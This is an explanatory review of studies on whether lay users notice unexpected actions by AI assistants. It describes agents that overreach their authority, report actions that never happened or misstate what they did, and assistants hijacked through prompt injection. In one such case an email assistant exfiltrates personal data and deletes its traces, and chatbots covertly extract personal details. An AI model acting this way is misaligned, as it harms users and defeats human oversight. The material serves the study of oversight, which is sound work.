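# How well lay users detect unexpected actions by AI assistants

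## What counts as an unexpected action, and how noticing is measured

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language and may also act on them. Current assistants can search the web, read and summarise a person's email, send messages and pay for goods. An assistant that carries out several steps by itself is usually called an agent. Many people who use assistants are lay users, who have no professional training in computing or security and want help with ordinary things such as travel, shopping or letters.

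Suppose a lay user types, "Find my sister a birthday present for under £40 and put it in my basket," and the assistant adds a teapot. It may also have searched the user's inbox for her sister's name to find out what the sister likes, and saved a summary of those tastes for future conversations. It may have messaged the sister to ask whether she already owns a teapot, and it may have paid for the teapot instead of leaving it in the basket. The user didn't ask for any of these additional actions. The user might be glad of the inbox search but mortified by the message.

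Each of these is an unexpected action if she would not have foreseen it. The term covers anything an assistant does that its user neither asked for nor would have foreseen from the request, whatever the cause. An action can count even if it is harmless or the user never notices it. She will probably find out about the message, since the sister is likely to answer it, and the payment will appear on a bank statement, but she may never find out about the inbox search or the saved summary.

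### How an assistant comes to act unasked

The language model at the centre of an assistant produces only text. Software around the model runs some of that text as commands and adds the results to the text that the model processes next. The things the model can command this way are its tools. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several of ChatGPT's tools: they make images, run program code, search files, and, in the case of one named "bio", store notes about the user. An assistant that operates a web browser works in the same loop, but with screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes in a screenshot, makes one move such as a click or a scroll, and receives a new screenshot. A simple form takes a handful of rounds and a longer job takes hundreds. A user who doesn't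 watch every round depends on the closing message and, if there is one, the action record, which is the list or summary of steps that an assistant shows during or after a task.

The model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as the same kind of text, and nothing reliably marks which is an instruction and which is only content to read. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this weakness by placing text in a web page, email or file that the assistant treats as an instruction. An assistant is hijacked when it follows a third party's instructions against its user's interest.

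The effect of an unexpected action can be delayed. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests such a case on language models, without human participants. The user asks for a two-line summary of an article that contains one line addressed to AI assistants. If the model saves that line in its notes as the user's own preference, the note carries over into later conversations, and an answer to an unrelated question may leave out a fact the user needed.

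Hijacking is one of several causes of unexpected actions. An assistant may also misread the request, or it may have the right goal but malfunction, for example by pressing the wrong button. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, analysed 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 people who had used such agents, many of them in technical jobs. One interviewee asked for a spreadsheet and got a survey questionnaire. Another lost a long screen recording when the agent accidentally clicked to stop it.

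Overreach occurs when an assistant does the task correctly but exceeds its authority in doing it. Rosset and colleagues give the example of buying a warranty when the user wanted only the product. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students generally rated an agent's work as successful but regretted steps they had not authorised, especially in an email task. Several were surprised to find that the agent had saved a useful schedule file to their directory without telling them. Even students who had explicitly asked for an action expected the agent to wait for separate approval before the final step.

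An action can also be unexpected because the user has never heard of the feature behind it, even though the feature works as the company intended. ChatGPT's memory is a likely example. Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 memory entries from chat histories donated by 80 regular users. They found that users had asked ChatGPT to remember something in only 84 cases, and classified the other 96% as started by the system. That share is best read as an upper limit, because the method searched users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save" and would have missed requests phrased differently. Saving useful details without being asked is also consistent with OpenAI's published policy, so from the company's side there is no fault to report.

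These causes can leave identical traces. One Reddit user in the collection of Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported that an agent had ordered two items without notice. The agent might have misjudged the quantity, added a second item on its own initiative, or clicked twice. A shop's default setting or a hidden instruction on the page could also have caused it. In each case the buyer sees two items on a receipt. *Remembered as Brief* was built around this ambiguity. The same omission can result from something the user once said, the model's own note about a passing remark, or a line planted by a stranger, and the answer on the screen may be the same in all three cases.

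Users describe unexpected actions in terms of what went against their wishes rather than what caused them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent departing from what its user expected. They divided these into 23 kinds, including running on without progress (15.4%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), reporting actions that never happened (10.3%), and acting outside the task (7.5%). These are shares of complaints on forums largely about programming, not measures of how often each kind occurs. Hijacking is not one of the 23 kinds, so if any of the posters encountered a hijacked assistant, the event was most likely classified as acting outside the task or leaking information.

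### What users believe assistants normally do

Whether an action is unexpected depends on what the user believes about the assistant as well as on what the assistant does. For example, a user who believes that an assistant forgets everything when a chat closes will be surprised if it mentions a detail from an earlier chat, but a user who believes that it stores every word will not. Researchers who decide in advance which actions are unexpected are therefore assuming something about what their participants believe.

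Those beliefs are often wrong. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses public data from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. Asked what a chatbot does when it responds, 28% correctly answered that it predicts which words should come next. Another 45% thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script, and 6% that a person in the background writes the reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly. Experience alone does not seem to correct these beliefs, though a single survey cannot show how any one person's beliefs change.

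For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 students at their university and watched them use Microsoft's Copilot inside the Edge browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Most thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results, which is fairly close to the truth. When results looked odd, they often blamed themselves for writing a poor prompt. When they could not explain why a link seemed out of place, many suspected paid placement, a habit carried over from search engines and social media. The researchers did not ask about hijacking, but users with this habit could easily mistake a planted link for an advertisement.

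People find memory harder to picture. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, most with technical or scientific backgrounds. Some believed that memory lasts only as long as one conversation. Others thought their chats went into the model's training data, and several said they did not know how memory worked or whether it existed. Someone who believes that memory ends with the conversation has no reason to look for saved notes like those Dash and colleagues counted. Lay users are unlikely to be surer about memory than these mostly technically or scientifically trained participants, but neither study tested that.

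Users can also expect too much of an assistant. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found 221 programming conversations in which the user's prompt assumed that the model could read live web pages, and others in which the prompt assumed access to the user's own machine. These users might have thought it normal for an assistant to open their files.

Many people have no settled expectations of what an agent will do. The first-time users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) worked out what an agent does from its results, because the interface gave them few clear cues. Users who learn this way may not recognize a deviation. If an agent messages a relative during their first session, for example, they may assume that agents normally do this.

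### From event to report

For a user to report an unexpected action, some sign of it must be visible. The user must then attend to the sign, find it odd, arrive at some explanation, and decide to tell someone.

Losses multiply across the five steps. If each step succeeded 60% of the time, an invented figure, fewer than 8 events in 100 would end in a report (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). Not every step is strictly required, since people can report something odd without explaining it. But the explanation has a large effect on what they do next. For example, a user who blames her own prompt rewrites it.

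When a failure is silent, meaning it produces no error message or other visible sign, detection fails at the first step. An answer that omits a vital fact is a silent failure because it looks complete. The next two steps can fail even when the evidence is one click away. In the study by Seymour and colleagues, a participant who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme considered an answer reliable partly because one citation led to a health service website. The participant didn't realize that "Sage & Thyme" was a mnemonic for talking to people in distress until the interviewer asked what the website was about. Even then, the participant judged the answer's claims correct because they sounded logical. Other participants said that the mere presence of citations was enough for them.

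People can also see something unexpected and explain it wrongly. In *SusBench* (2025), researchers inserted manipulative pop-ups, protection plans and promotional offers into websites that people were browsing without an AI assistant. When asked afterwards, only four participants (13.8%) said they had suspected the researchers of making the changes. Some of the others had seen the pop-ups but attributed them to the website or to how companies advertise.

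### The measures

Three rates measure how well users detect unexpected actions. The noticing rate is the share of cases with an unexpected action in which the user says that something seemed wrong. The identification rate is the share of all cases with an unexpected action in which the user also correctly says what was wrong, so it cannot exceed the noticing rate. The false alarm rate is the share of cases without an unexpected action in which the user says that something seemed wrong.

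The last of these is easy to forget, and without it a noticing rate means little. A user who declares every session suspicious has a noticing rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for problems such as reading radar screens, deals with this by splitting performance into two numbers. Write H for the noticing rate and F for the false alarm rate, and let z turn a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and smaller proportions give negative values. Then

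d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the user tells abnormal sessions from normal ones. It is zero when she reports a problem equally often in both. Response bias, c, measures how reluctant she is to report a problem, and is positive if she tends to stay quiet and negative if she reports readily. Both formulas assume that the user's impressions of normal and abnormal sessions follow bell curves of equal width. This simplifies the calculation but may not hold.

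In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 sessions contain an unexpected action. Users notice 20% of those 10 and raise a false alarm in 2% of the other 990.

| | Something seemed wrong | Nothing seemed wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected action | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Normal session | about 20 | about 970 | 990 |

Of the roughly 22 suspicions, 2 are right, or about 9%. Since z(0.20) is −0.84 and z(0.02) is −2.05, d′ is about 1.2 and c is about 1.4, which means these users can tell the difference to some extent and are slow to speak up. Most of their suspicions are still wrong because unexpected actions are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 sessions contained an unexpected action and d′ and c stayed the same, there would be 100 true suspicions and 10 false ones, so about 91% would be right. An experiment that stages an attack in every second session can therefore make users' suspicions look far more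 trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use.

Small samples also make noticing rates imprecise. Two noticed cases out of ten are compatible with a true noticing rate from about 6% to about 51%. If every participant in a study encounters an unexpected action, there are no normal sessions from which to calculate a false alarm rate or d′.

Results also depend on who takes part. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested 303 people in an experiment on hijacked assistants, and 89.1% of them held at least a bachelor's degree. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people, 45% of whom worked in software engineering.

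### Why the wording of the question changes the answer

Researchers can wait for participants to remark on something, ask them afterwards whether they saw anything unusual, or warn them beforehand that the assistant may misbehave. These procedures produce different noticing rates from the same people, and a better questionnaire would not remove the differences.

A warning can raise the noticing rate without improving users' judgement. If the users in the example are told that the assistant might be compromised, they may become wary enough to question 10% of normal sessions. If their sensitivity (d′) stays at 1.2, their noticing rate rises from 20% to about 47%, but in 1,000 sessions they raise about 5 true suspicions and 99 false ones, so the share that are right falls below 5%. A warning may also raise d′ by making people look harder, but readers can distinguish the two effects only if the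 study reports false alarms. Studies that warn participants measure what users can detect when they are looking for it. Studies that don't warn them come closer to measuring what users notice in ordinary use. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), for example, the instructions to 180 participants never mentioned the word "error".

Asking users afterwards whether they noticed anything relies on their memory and hints that there was something to notice. What they remember also depends on prompting. In a survey by Mittal and colleagues, only 36 of 73 experienced users described a specific failure when asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, and together they covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. When participants were shown short written scenarios, at least some of them recognised each of the 23 kinds from their own experience. Excessive flattery was the most extreme case, since nobody had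 mentioned it unprompted but 81% of those who rated it said they had encountered it. Scenarios can also bias the answers, because a well-written one can persuade people that something similar once happened to them.

Self-ratings are even weaker evidence. The same participants scored how easy each failure would be to notice, and they rated the failures they considered most severe as the hardest to notice. These scores are only opinions about noticing. People also can't report having experienced a failure that they never noticed. Just 1 of 14 raters said that an agent had ever exposed their information, which may mean that exposure is rare or that people seldom find out. Likewise, 143 of the 180 participants in *Is That Clear?* said that they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI, but this is their own description of their habits.

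### Three reasons people miss things

Psychologists had studied this kind of failure for decades before AI assistants existed. They call it automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a machine less well when it usually works. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people run a simulated flight task in which an automatic system watched the engine gauges while they steered and managed fuel. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had been steadily reliable were much worse at catching its failures than participants whose automation had varied in reliability. When the gauges were their only task, participants in both conditions detected failures very well. A user who hands an errand to an assistant in order to do something else is more like the participants who had several tasks.

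Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something in plain view while attention is on something else. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris gave the best-known demonstration in 1999, when they asked people to count the passes in a film of a basketball game. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the players and was on screen for several seconds. Similarly, a user who is checking an action record to see whether their teapot has arrived can miss an unexpected action listed in plain view.

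The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported it in 2005 from a laboratory task modelled on baggage screening. Observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Later work by Wolfe's group attributed most of the increase in misses to a shift in response bias, in which people who rarely find a target become more willing to answer that there is none. In the terms above, c rises while d′ hardly changes. The invented example also has a rate of one in a hundred, so a noticing rate measured with frequent attacks would probably not hold where attacks are rare.

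## Whether users notice a hijacked assistant

*Are You Sure?* reports the largest experiment on this question. The researchers built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), on which people do realistic jobs with an assistant's help. They recruited 303 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant did three jobs in a session of about 40 minutes. The assistant was hijacked in all three, but nobody told the participants. A short tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on getting the work done.

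### What the participants saw

In one of the platform's nine tasks, the participant chose the best way to make a journey. The assistant compared ride companies and recommended one, but it overstated the competitor's fare by $10. The rest of the comparison was correct, so it looked like careful work.

In another job, the participant went through an inbox and answered messages. Meanwhile, the assistant gathered personal details from other emails, sent them to an outsider, and deleted both the outsider's message and its own reply, which left the inbox looking tidy. In a third job, the assistant wrote cover letters, one of which said "Universität" instead of "University".

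These jobs gave participants very different chances of noticing the hijacking. Anyone who read the cover letter slowly could see the German word. The wrong fare was also on the screen, but only someone who knew the right fare could tell it was wrong. The assistant had removed the evidence of the email theft, leaving almost nothing to notice, so a participant who missed it had not necessarily been careless.

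A questionnaire about each job asked whether the participant had noticed anything "unusual or questionable", with the options yes, no and unsure. The researchers counted both yes and unsure as noticing. Participants who gave either answer then described what they had noticed. A description counted as a correct identification only if it explained the mechanism behind the attack, which is harder than saying what went wrong. A participant who wrote only that the letter had a German word in it may well not have met this standard.

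Each participant was also shown one of three warnings. The mildest was a disclaimer that appeared once, at the start. The persistent reminder was a small icon and a line of text beside every answer. The interrupting alert stopped the work when the assistant produced something suspicious, and stayed until the participant acknowledged it. No group worked without a warning, but only 24% of the people shown the disclaimer noticed it, so the disclaimer group's results are the closest to ordinary use.

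### How many noticed

Participants noticed 8.6% of the attacks with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. The table also shows the rates for technical professionals, who made up 39% of the sample. The case counts are based on an assumed three jobs for each person in the paper's tables.

| Warning | Cases | Noticing rate | Technical professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
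| One-time disclaimer | 549 | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Persistent reminder | 180 | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 180 | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Far fewer participants could say what the attack was. Under the disclaimer, they correctly identified 2.7% of the attacks. One sentence in the paper calls this figure a perception rate, which contradicts the 8.6%, but elsewhere the figure clearly means correct identification. That sentence also gives 17.2% for the alert, which is presumably an identification rate too.

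According to the abstract, 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks, but this is almost certainly a mistake. No whole number of the 183 people listed in the tables for the disclaimer group comes to 8.6%, while 47 noticed cases out of 549 does. The rate is higher when counting people instead of cases, since 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something in at least one of their three jobs.

The group sizes are a more serious problem. According to the text, random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the tables list 183, 60 and 60. The researchers seem to have used the table sizes in their calculations, because those sizes reproduce the overall noticing rate of 14.1%. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce groups that uneven. Either the researchers planned an uneven split and misreported it, or they regrouped people afterwards. If they regrouped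 people, the comparison between warnings is no longer randomised, and the groups may differ in ways other than the warning.

The experiment also had no attack-free jobs, so it has no false alarm rate, and some of the 8.6% may come from people who would have answered yes or unsure after a normal job too. Under the disclaimer, participants noticed something in 6.3% of cover-letter cases, where the German word was in plain view, and in 9.3% of email cases, where the theft had erased its own traces. About 60 people did each job under the disclaimer, so the difference is roughly two people and could easily be due to chance. The similar rates for such different attacks hint that a few people in every hundred answer yes or unsure whatever the assistant does.

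The questionnaire may have alerted participants to the manipulation. The published example, for the cover-letter job, ends by stating that one letter contained manipulated content and asking how serious that would be. Each participant answered three questionnaires, so if the others ended the same way, participants knew by the second one that the assistant could be manipulated.

The 8.6% figure is more likely to overestimate than underestimate how often people notice attacks like these without help, because it counts "unsure" answers as noticing and participants were alerted that something might be wrong. The 2.7% figure may be too low, because it counts only participants who explained how the attack worked.

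### What the warnings achieved

Both stronger warnings, the alert and the reminder, did better than the disclaimer by more than chance would readily explain. The researchers rank the alert above the reminder, but the two differ by 9 cases out of 180, which chance could easily produce.

The alert helped much more in some jobs than in others. When the assistant answered a question from the web with invented citations, the share of users who noticed rose from 9.8% with the disclaimer to 50% with the alert. For the cover letters, it rose from 6.3% to 40%. The increases were smaller for the journey, from 7.9% to 15%, and for the email job, from 9.3% to 15%.

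The researchers explain this by the effort that checking takes. A participant who stops to look at a citation or a letter can find the problem quickly, but checking an itinerary or the authenticity of an email takes much more work. People who have just been interrupted may not do that work, or may not know how. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the effort of checking independently of other factors. The email job was also the only one in which the assistant deleted the evidence, so even a thorough search could have found nothing.

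These percentages come from small groups. If the 60 people with the alert were spread evenly over the jobs, about 20 did each one. Ten out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 30% to 70%, and 3 out of 20 with one from 5% to 36%. The alert probably helped more with the search than with the journey, but the size of the difference is too uncertain to rely on.

An alert of this kind also requires software to have detected the problem. Every job in HAT-Lab contained an attack, so an alert could always point to a real one. Outside the laboratory, software would miss some attacks and flag harmless actions, and after enough false alerts many users would probably dismiss them unread. The experiment shows how people respond to a good detector, but not how they would respond to an unreliable one or how much they would notice on their own. The alert itself may explain part of the rise in noticing,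 since a participant who has just seen one can truthfully say that something seemed questionable. The rise in correct identifications, from 2.7% to 17.2%, is better evidence that some people understood the problem.

Many participants who saw the reminder or the alert but still missed the attack reported afterwards that their trust in AI systems had increased. An IT professional who missed the attack said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them. The evidence is thin, because it consists of self-reported changes in trust and a few remarks, and enjoying a well-made platform may also have raised participants' trust. If the effect is real, a weak warning could leave some users worse off than no warning, because they would miss the attack and be more trusting next time.

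The researchers conclude from participants' ratings that people welcome interruptions. Among participants given the alert, those who missed the attack rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, and those who noticed it rated it 3.96. These ratings suggest that people would put up with an alert, but they are a poor argument for using one, because the higher ratings came from the participants it had failed to help.

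### Confidence and expertise

Before they started, 96.4% of participants said they were at least moderately confident of spotting problems in an AI system's output, and 75.9% said they often or always checked it. Neither answer predicted how often they noticed attacks. Participants with high confidence noticed 8.0% of attacks, and the rest noticed 8.9%. Those who said they checked often noticed 8.3%, against 8.2% for the others. A company or public body would therefore learn very little by asking its users how well they would cope with a hijacked assistant.

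The paper's findings on initial trust in AI differ depending on whether cases or people are counted. Across all cases, participants who began with high trust noticed as many attacks as those who began with low trust. However, the 85 people who noticed at least one attack had begun with slightly lower trust than the other 218 (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5). The significance levels for the comparison between these two groups also differ between the paper's text and its table, and for self-rated vigilance they fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold. People with less initial trust in AI may be slightly better at noticing attacks, but the paper does not establish this.

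The study's strongest predictors of whether participants noticed an attack were ratings they gave after the job, in the same questionnaire that asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Participants noticed 24.3% of attacks in jobs where they said the assistant's work had not matched their expectations, and 6.9% in the other jobs. Ratings of trust in the assistant's work showed a similar contrast. Someone who has just seen a German word in an English letter will naturally say that the letter was not what they expected, so the rating probably resulted from noticing the attack and did not cause it.

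Technical professionals did worse than everyone else under all three warnings, which the researchers call the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts judge the quality of an assistant's work but assume the assistant is acting honestly. In a task where the assistant recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals who saw the disclaimer noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others.

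Technical skill gave no visible protection in these data, but the overall difference between professionals and everyone else could be due to chance, which the paper does not test. Under the disclaimer, the rates correspond to 14 noticed cases out of 207 for professionals and 33 out of 342 for everyone else. By a standard test, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in four if there were no real difference. In the software job, 8.1% amounts to a handful of people. Professionals may also have faced a different mix of attacks because, according to an appendix, the researchers gave the set of jobs containing the medical report and the two programming jobs to people with relevant backgrounds.

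The result for education is stronger. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, while those with less education noticed 10.7%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. People under 35 noticed 9.4% and older people noticed 5.5%, but the evidence for this difference is weaker, and it would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for testing ten factors.

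These results matter because few of the participants were typical lay users. Seventy per cent were under 35, and 87% used AI systems frequently or every day. The general public is older and less educated than this sample, and the findings on age and education point in opposite directions, so a study of ordinary users could produce a result above or below 8.6%.

### Why users missed the attacks

The researchers sort participants' remarks into six patterns of thinking. They consider the most basic to be task-focused tunnelling, in which people concentrate so hard on the job that they have no attention left for anything else. This pattern closely resembles inattentional blindness. One participant said he was "more focused on solving problems". In another pattern, partial verification, people check the first few results and trust the rest. One student said, "I only checked the first few things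 if they matched."

Some participants saw a risk but accepted it because the assistant was so useful, which the paper calls utility override. In algorithmic adherence, people assume that an assistant that does good work must also be safe. In vigilance degradation, which is similar to automation complacency, people gradually become less careful after a run of good experiences. In transparency preference, people tend to take a warning as a sign that the system is trustworthy.

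All six patterns are believable, and most have precedents in older research on automation, but they are weaker as an explanation of this experiment. The researchers illustrate each pattern with one or two quotations and do not count how many participants showed it. People are often poor judges of why they failed to see something, and a participant who has just learned that he missed an attack will look for a reason. The patterns also don't account for attacks that left almost nothing to see, such as the email theft, which even a user concentrating only on security might have missed.

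The researchers also claim that the patterns follow one another. Users discover how useful the assistant is, so they check it less, trust it more, and eventually defer to it entirely. A 40-minute session with a different assistant for each job can't show this progression. That would take weeks of observation, which the researchers recommend for future work.

They also propose using HAT-Lab for training, where people can be deceived safely. Of the participants who noticed an attack when given the reminder or the alert, over 90% said they would be more careful in future. But these were the participants who had done best, and they said this only minutes after the attack. The study didn't check whether they later noticed more attacks.

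### Other experiments with compromised chatbots

No one appears to have published a replication of the HAT-Lab experiment. Two experiments from 2025 studied a closely related subject, but their chatbots could only talk and left any action to the user.

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) tested 15 people who were familiar with Windows but were not security professionals. The participants believed they were trying out a new chatbot that would help them set up a work laptop. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice for the first three tasks. The researchers then secretly replaced it with a version that gave bad advice for the last two, such as choosing a password of three or four letters or switching off the screen lock. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. When asked open questions about the chatbot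 at the end of the session, no participant reported suspecting a deception.

In this study, unlike in HAT-Lab, the same people rated a good chatbot and a bad one. They distrusted the bad one in 17 of 28 ratings (61%) and the good one in 8 of 42 (19%). If distrust stood for noticing, sensitivity (d′) would be about 1.1, so these participants could tell the two apart to some extent. The comparison is rough because the researchers classified middling ratings partly by whether the person had followed the advice. The good chatbot also made mistakes, including a suggestion to leave the screen unlocked for up to 45 minutes, so some of the distrust in it was justified.

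Participants who distrusted the chatbot did not arrive at the right explanation. One thought it was just putting convenience ahead of security. Another took its last answers "with a grain of salt" but still considered it helpful overall. Distrust also did not always change what participants did. One with no experience of firewalls had "little confidence" in the instructions but followed them anyway. The study setup encouraged this, since the task descriptions told participants to act on the chatbot's advice and they had no internet access to check it. A suspicious user at home could have searched for a second opinion.

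Prior knowledge made a large difference to whether participants distrusted bad advice. Five of six distrusted the advice to disable the screen lock, which most could see was risky. Only two of six distrusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which sounds like extra protection but is wrong because the programs interfere with each other. Participants also judged the chatbot by whether its directions worked. One person's trust rose during the screen-lock task, apparently because the chatbot had correctly described where to find the setting it told her to switch off. An attacker would benefit from this habit, since a hijacked assistant can still do the visible part of a task well.

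*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a proper control group. The researchers randomly gave 502 people either an ordinary chatbot or one with secret instructions to collect personal details. The participants came from Prolific, had used chatbots before, and were 37 years old on average. The malicious instructions came from whoever set up the chatbots rather than from an outside hijacker, but the user is in much the same position. The researchers measured trust and discomfort but did not ask participants whether anything seemed wrong.

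People noticed when one version of the assistant asked for personal details at every turn. They expressed discomfort in about a third of those conversations, and one said it felt like an interrogation. Some invented names to protect themselves. Another version, which answered the user's question before asking for details, aroused almost as much suspicion. The researchers compared some participants' answers with their Prolific profiles and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to one of these two versions.

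A third version offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, and promised confidentiality. It collected less information than the pushy versions but significantly more than the ordinary chatbot. Participants trusted it about as much as the ordinary one and found its questions about as relevant, and none reported discomfort. False details were also rare, with four confirmed cases compared with three for the ordinary chatbot. In the other conversations, participants had become wary mostly because of how the chatbot asked, and they did not suspect this version, which had the same purpose but asked more politely.

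## Watching an assistant while it acts

An agent that works in a web browser can let its user watch. Usually, one side of the screen shows the web page where the agent scrolls, types and clicks. The other side shows a running commentary, which may include the agent's plan, latest step and stated reasons. The user can normally pause the agent, stop it or take over. The agent sometimes pauses on its own to show a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve an action before the agent takes it.

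A user who watches an assistant live, rather than only reading the results, can stop an unexpected action before it does any harm. But she has to be looking at the right part of the screen when it happens. For example, an assistant can add a second teapot to a basket with one click, and the only sign on the page may be a small basket counter changing from 1 to 2. The user will probably miss this if she is reading the assistant's reasons for choosing the first teapot.

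### Two views that compete for attention

Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) saw this happen repeatedly in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*. They asked 14 employees of a large technology company to design how an agent should behave towards its user. Each participant chose what the agent would display and when it would ask questions, then ran it on a real coffee chain's website, logged in to an account with payment details. Six of the 14 were software or machine-learning engineers, but only two had used such an agent before.

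The participants watched closely, but the researchers identify seven who missed quick actions, such as an item going into the cart, and could not accurately recall afterwards what the agent had done. One expected a single item at checkout and found four. Another had switched off the markers that highlight each action on the page and did not realise that the agent had added four croissants. Seven people had trouble following the page and the commentary together. A partly different group of seven paused the agent to catch up, and one person gave up on the commentary and watched only the page.

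Seven out of 14 can't be treated as a noticing rate, because the researchers did not plant unexpected actions or count how many each person missed. The participants were also thinking aloud and judging their own designs, which left them less attention for the agent. On the other hand, they were more technical than most users and had been asked to observe. The study is good evidence that attentive people miss actions in plain view, but not of how often they do.

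A fuller commentary did not solve the problem. One participant made the agent describe everything it did and got "way too much text". Another displayed only the names of the actions and could not work out the agent's strategy as it searched the menu for drinks with oat milk. The commentary could also be wrong. In one run the agent put a medium latte in the cart but stated in its reasoning that it had added a large one, so anyone relying on the commentary would have thought the order was correct.

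Professionals often respond to long agent output by reading less of it. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the agent's displayed reasoning or stopped reading it because it was too long or took too much attention. How closely they watched depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as the task went on.

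People may not notice when their attention slips. The first stage of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how 12 people used AI in everyday life. The participants could describe times when they had supervised an agent less carefully, but often had not recognised it at the time. This limits the value of a pause button, because users who don't know they have stopped following have no reason to press it.

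### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Dark patterns are page designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 2025) used them to compare people supervising an agent with people doing the same tasks themselves. They built 16 websites modelled on popular shopping, social media and video services, each with one dark pattern and one ordinary task. Their 22 participants, recruited through social media and word of mouth, were 31 years old on average, and all but one had a university degree.

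Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on the other eight. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation. When supervising, they watched a recording of Operator at work, with its written plan beside it. They could pause the recording, signal approval by letting it continue, or signal disagreement by skipping the task. The researchers then judged whether each participant had avoided the dark pattern and asked whether they had been aware of one.

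Across the 16 tasks, people avoided the dark pattern an average of 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when supervising an assistant. According to the paper's text, supervision helped in 14 tasks, but the results table shows an improvement in 10, no change in four where everyone had already succeeded alone, and a decline in two.

Operator was responsible for much of this success. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and asked for confirmation at the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, supervisors in those 11 tasks only had to let the agent continue. The five tasks where it asked for confirmation are a better test of what the supervisors contributed.

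| Dark pattern | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings already selected for the user | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded choice | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Optional registration made to look compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Average of the other 11 | 90% | 98% |

On these five tasks, supervisors succeeded 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Each percentage in the first five rows comes from only about 10 to 12 people, so the results for single patterns are very uncertain, and the decline for registration could easily be chance. People working alone had accepted registration as normal because so many websites require it, and a supervisor would have little reason to object to an agent that registered.

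People can also avoid a dark pattern without noticing it. Supervisors often skipped a task because the agent had done something they didn't expect, such as agreeing to terms and conditions without scrolling through them. That counted as avoidance even if they had no idea what was wrong with the page. When asked directly, supervisors said they had not been aware of a dark pattern 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people working alone. This difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that supervision helped people notice the manipulation. Every website contained a dark pattern, so the study could not measure a false alarm rate.

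Tang and colleagues attribute the lower awareness to attentional tunnelling, in which supervisors look only where the agent is working. Four participants said they had focused only on the product the agent selected and missed manipulative claims about the others. Two inspected only the tab the agent had opened. "I did not even see other ones," one participant said of the products the agent had not selected.

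The divided screen also had drawbacks. Eight people said they switched back and forth between its halves and often missed actions because the display changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which distracted them from the page. Participants also disliked having the agent choose a product for them when several were suitable.

Live supervision at home would probably be harder than this. The recordings left out the long waits during which a supervisor's attention drifts. Participants could also skip a task without consequence, whereas a user who stops a real agent has to finish the errand herself. The gain in avoidance therefore partly reflects people's willingness to abandon a task that wasn't theirs.

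### Approving a plan before the work begins

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Besides watching the agent work, the developers set limits before it started, worked out a plan with it, and reviewed the result afterwards. A plan is attractive for lay users because they can read it at their own speed while they still remember exactly what they wanted.

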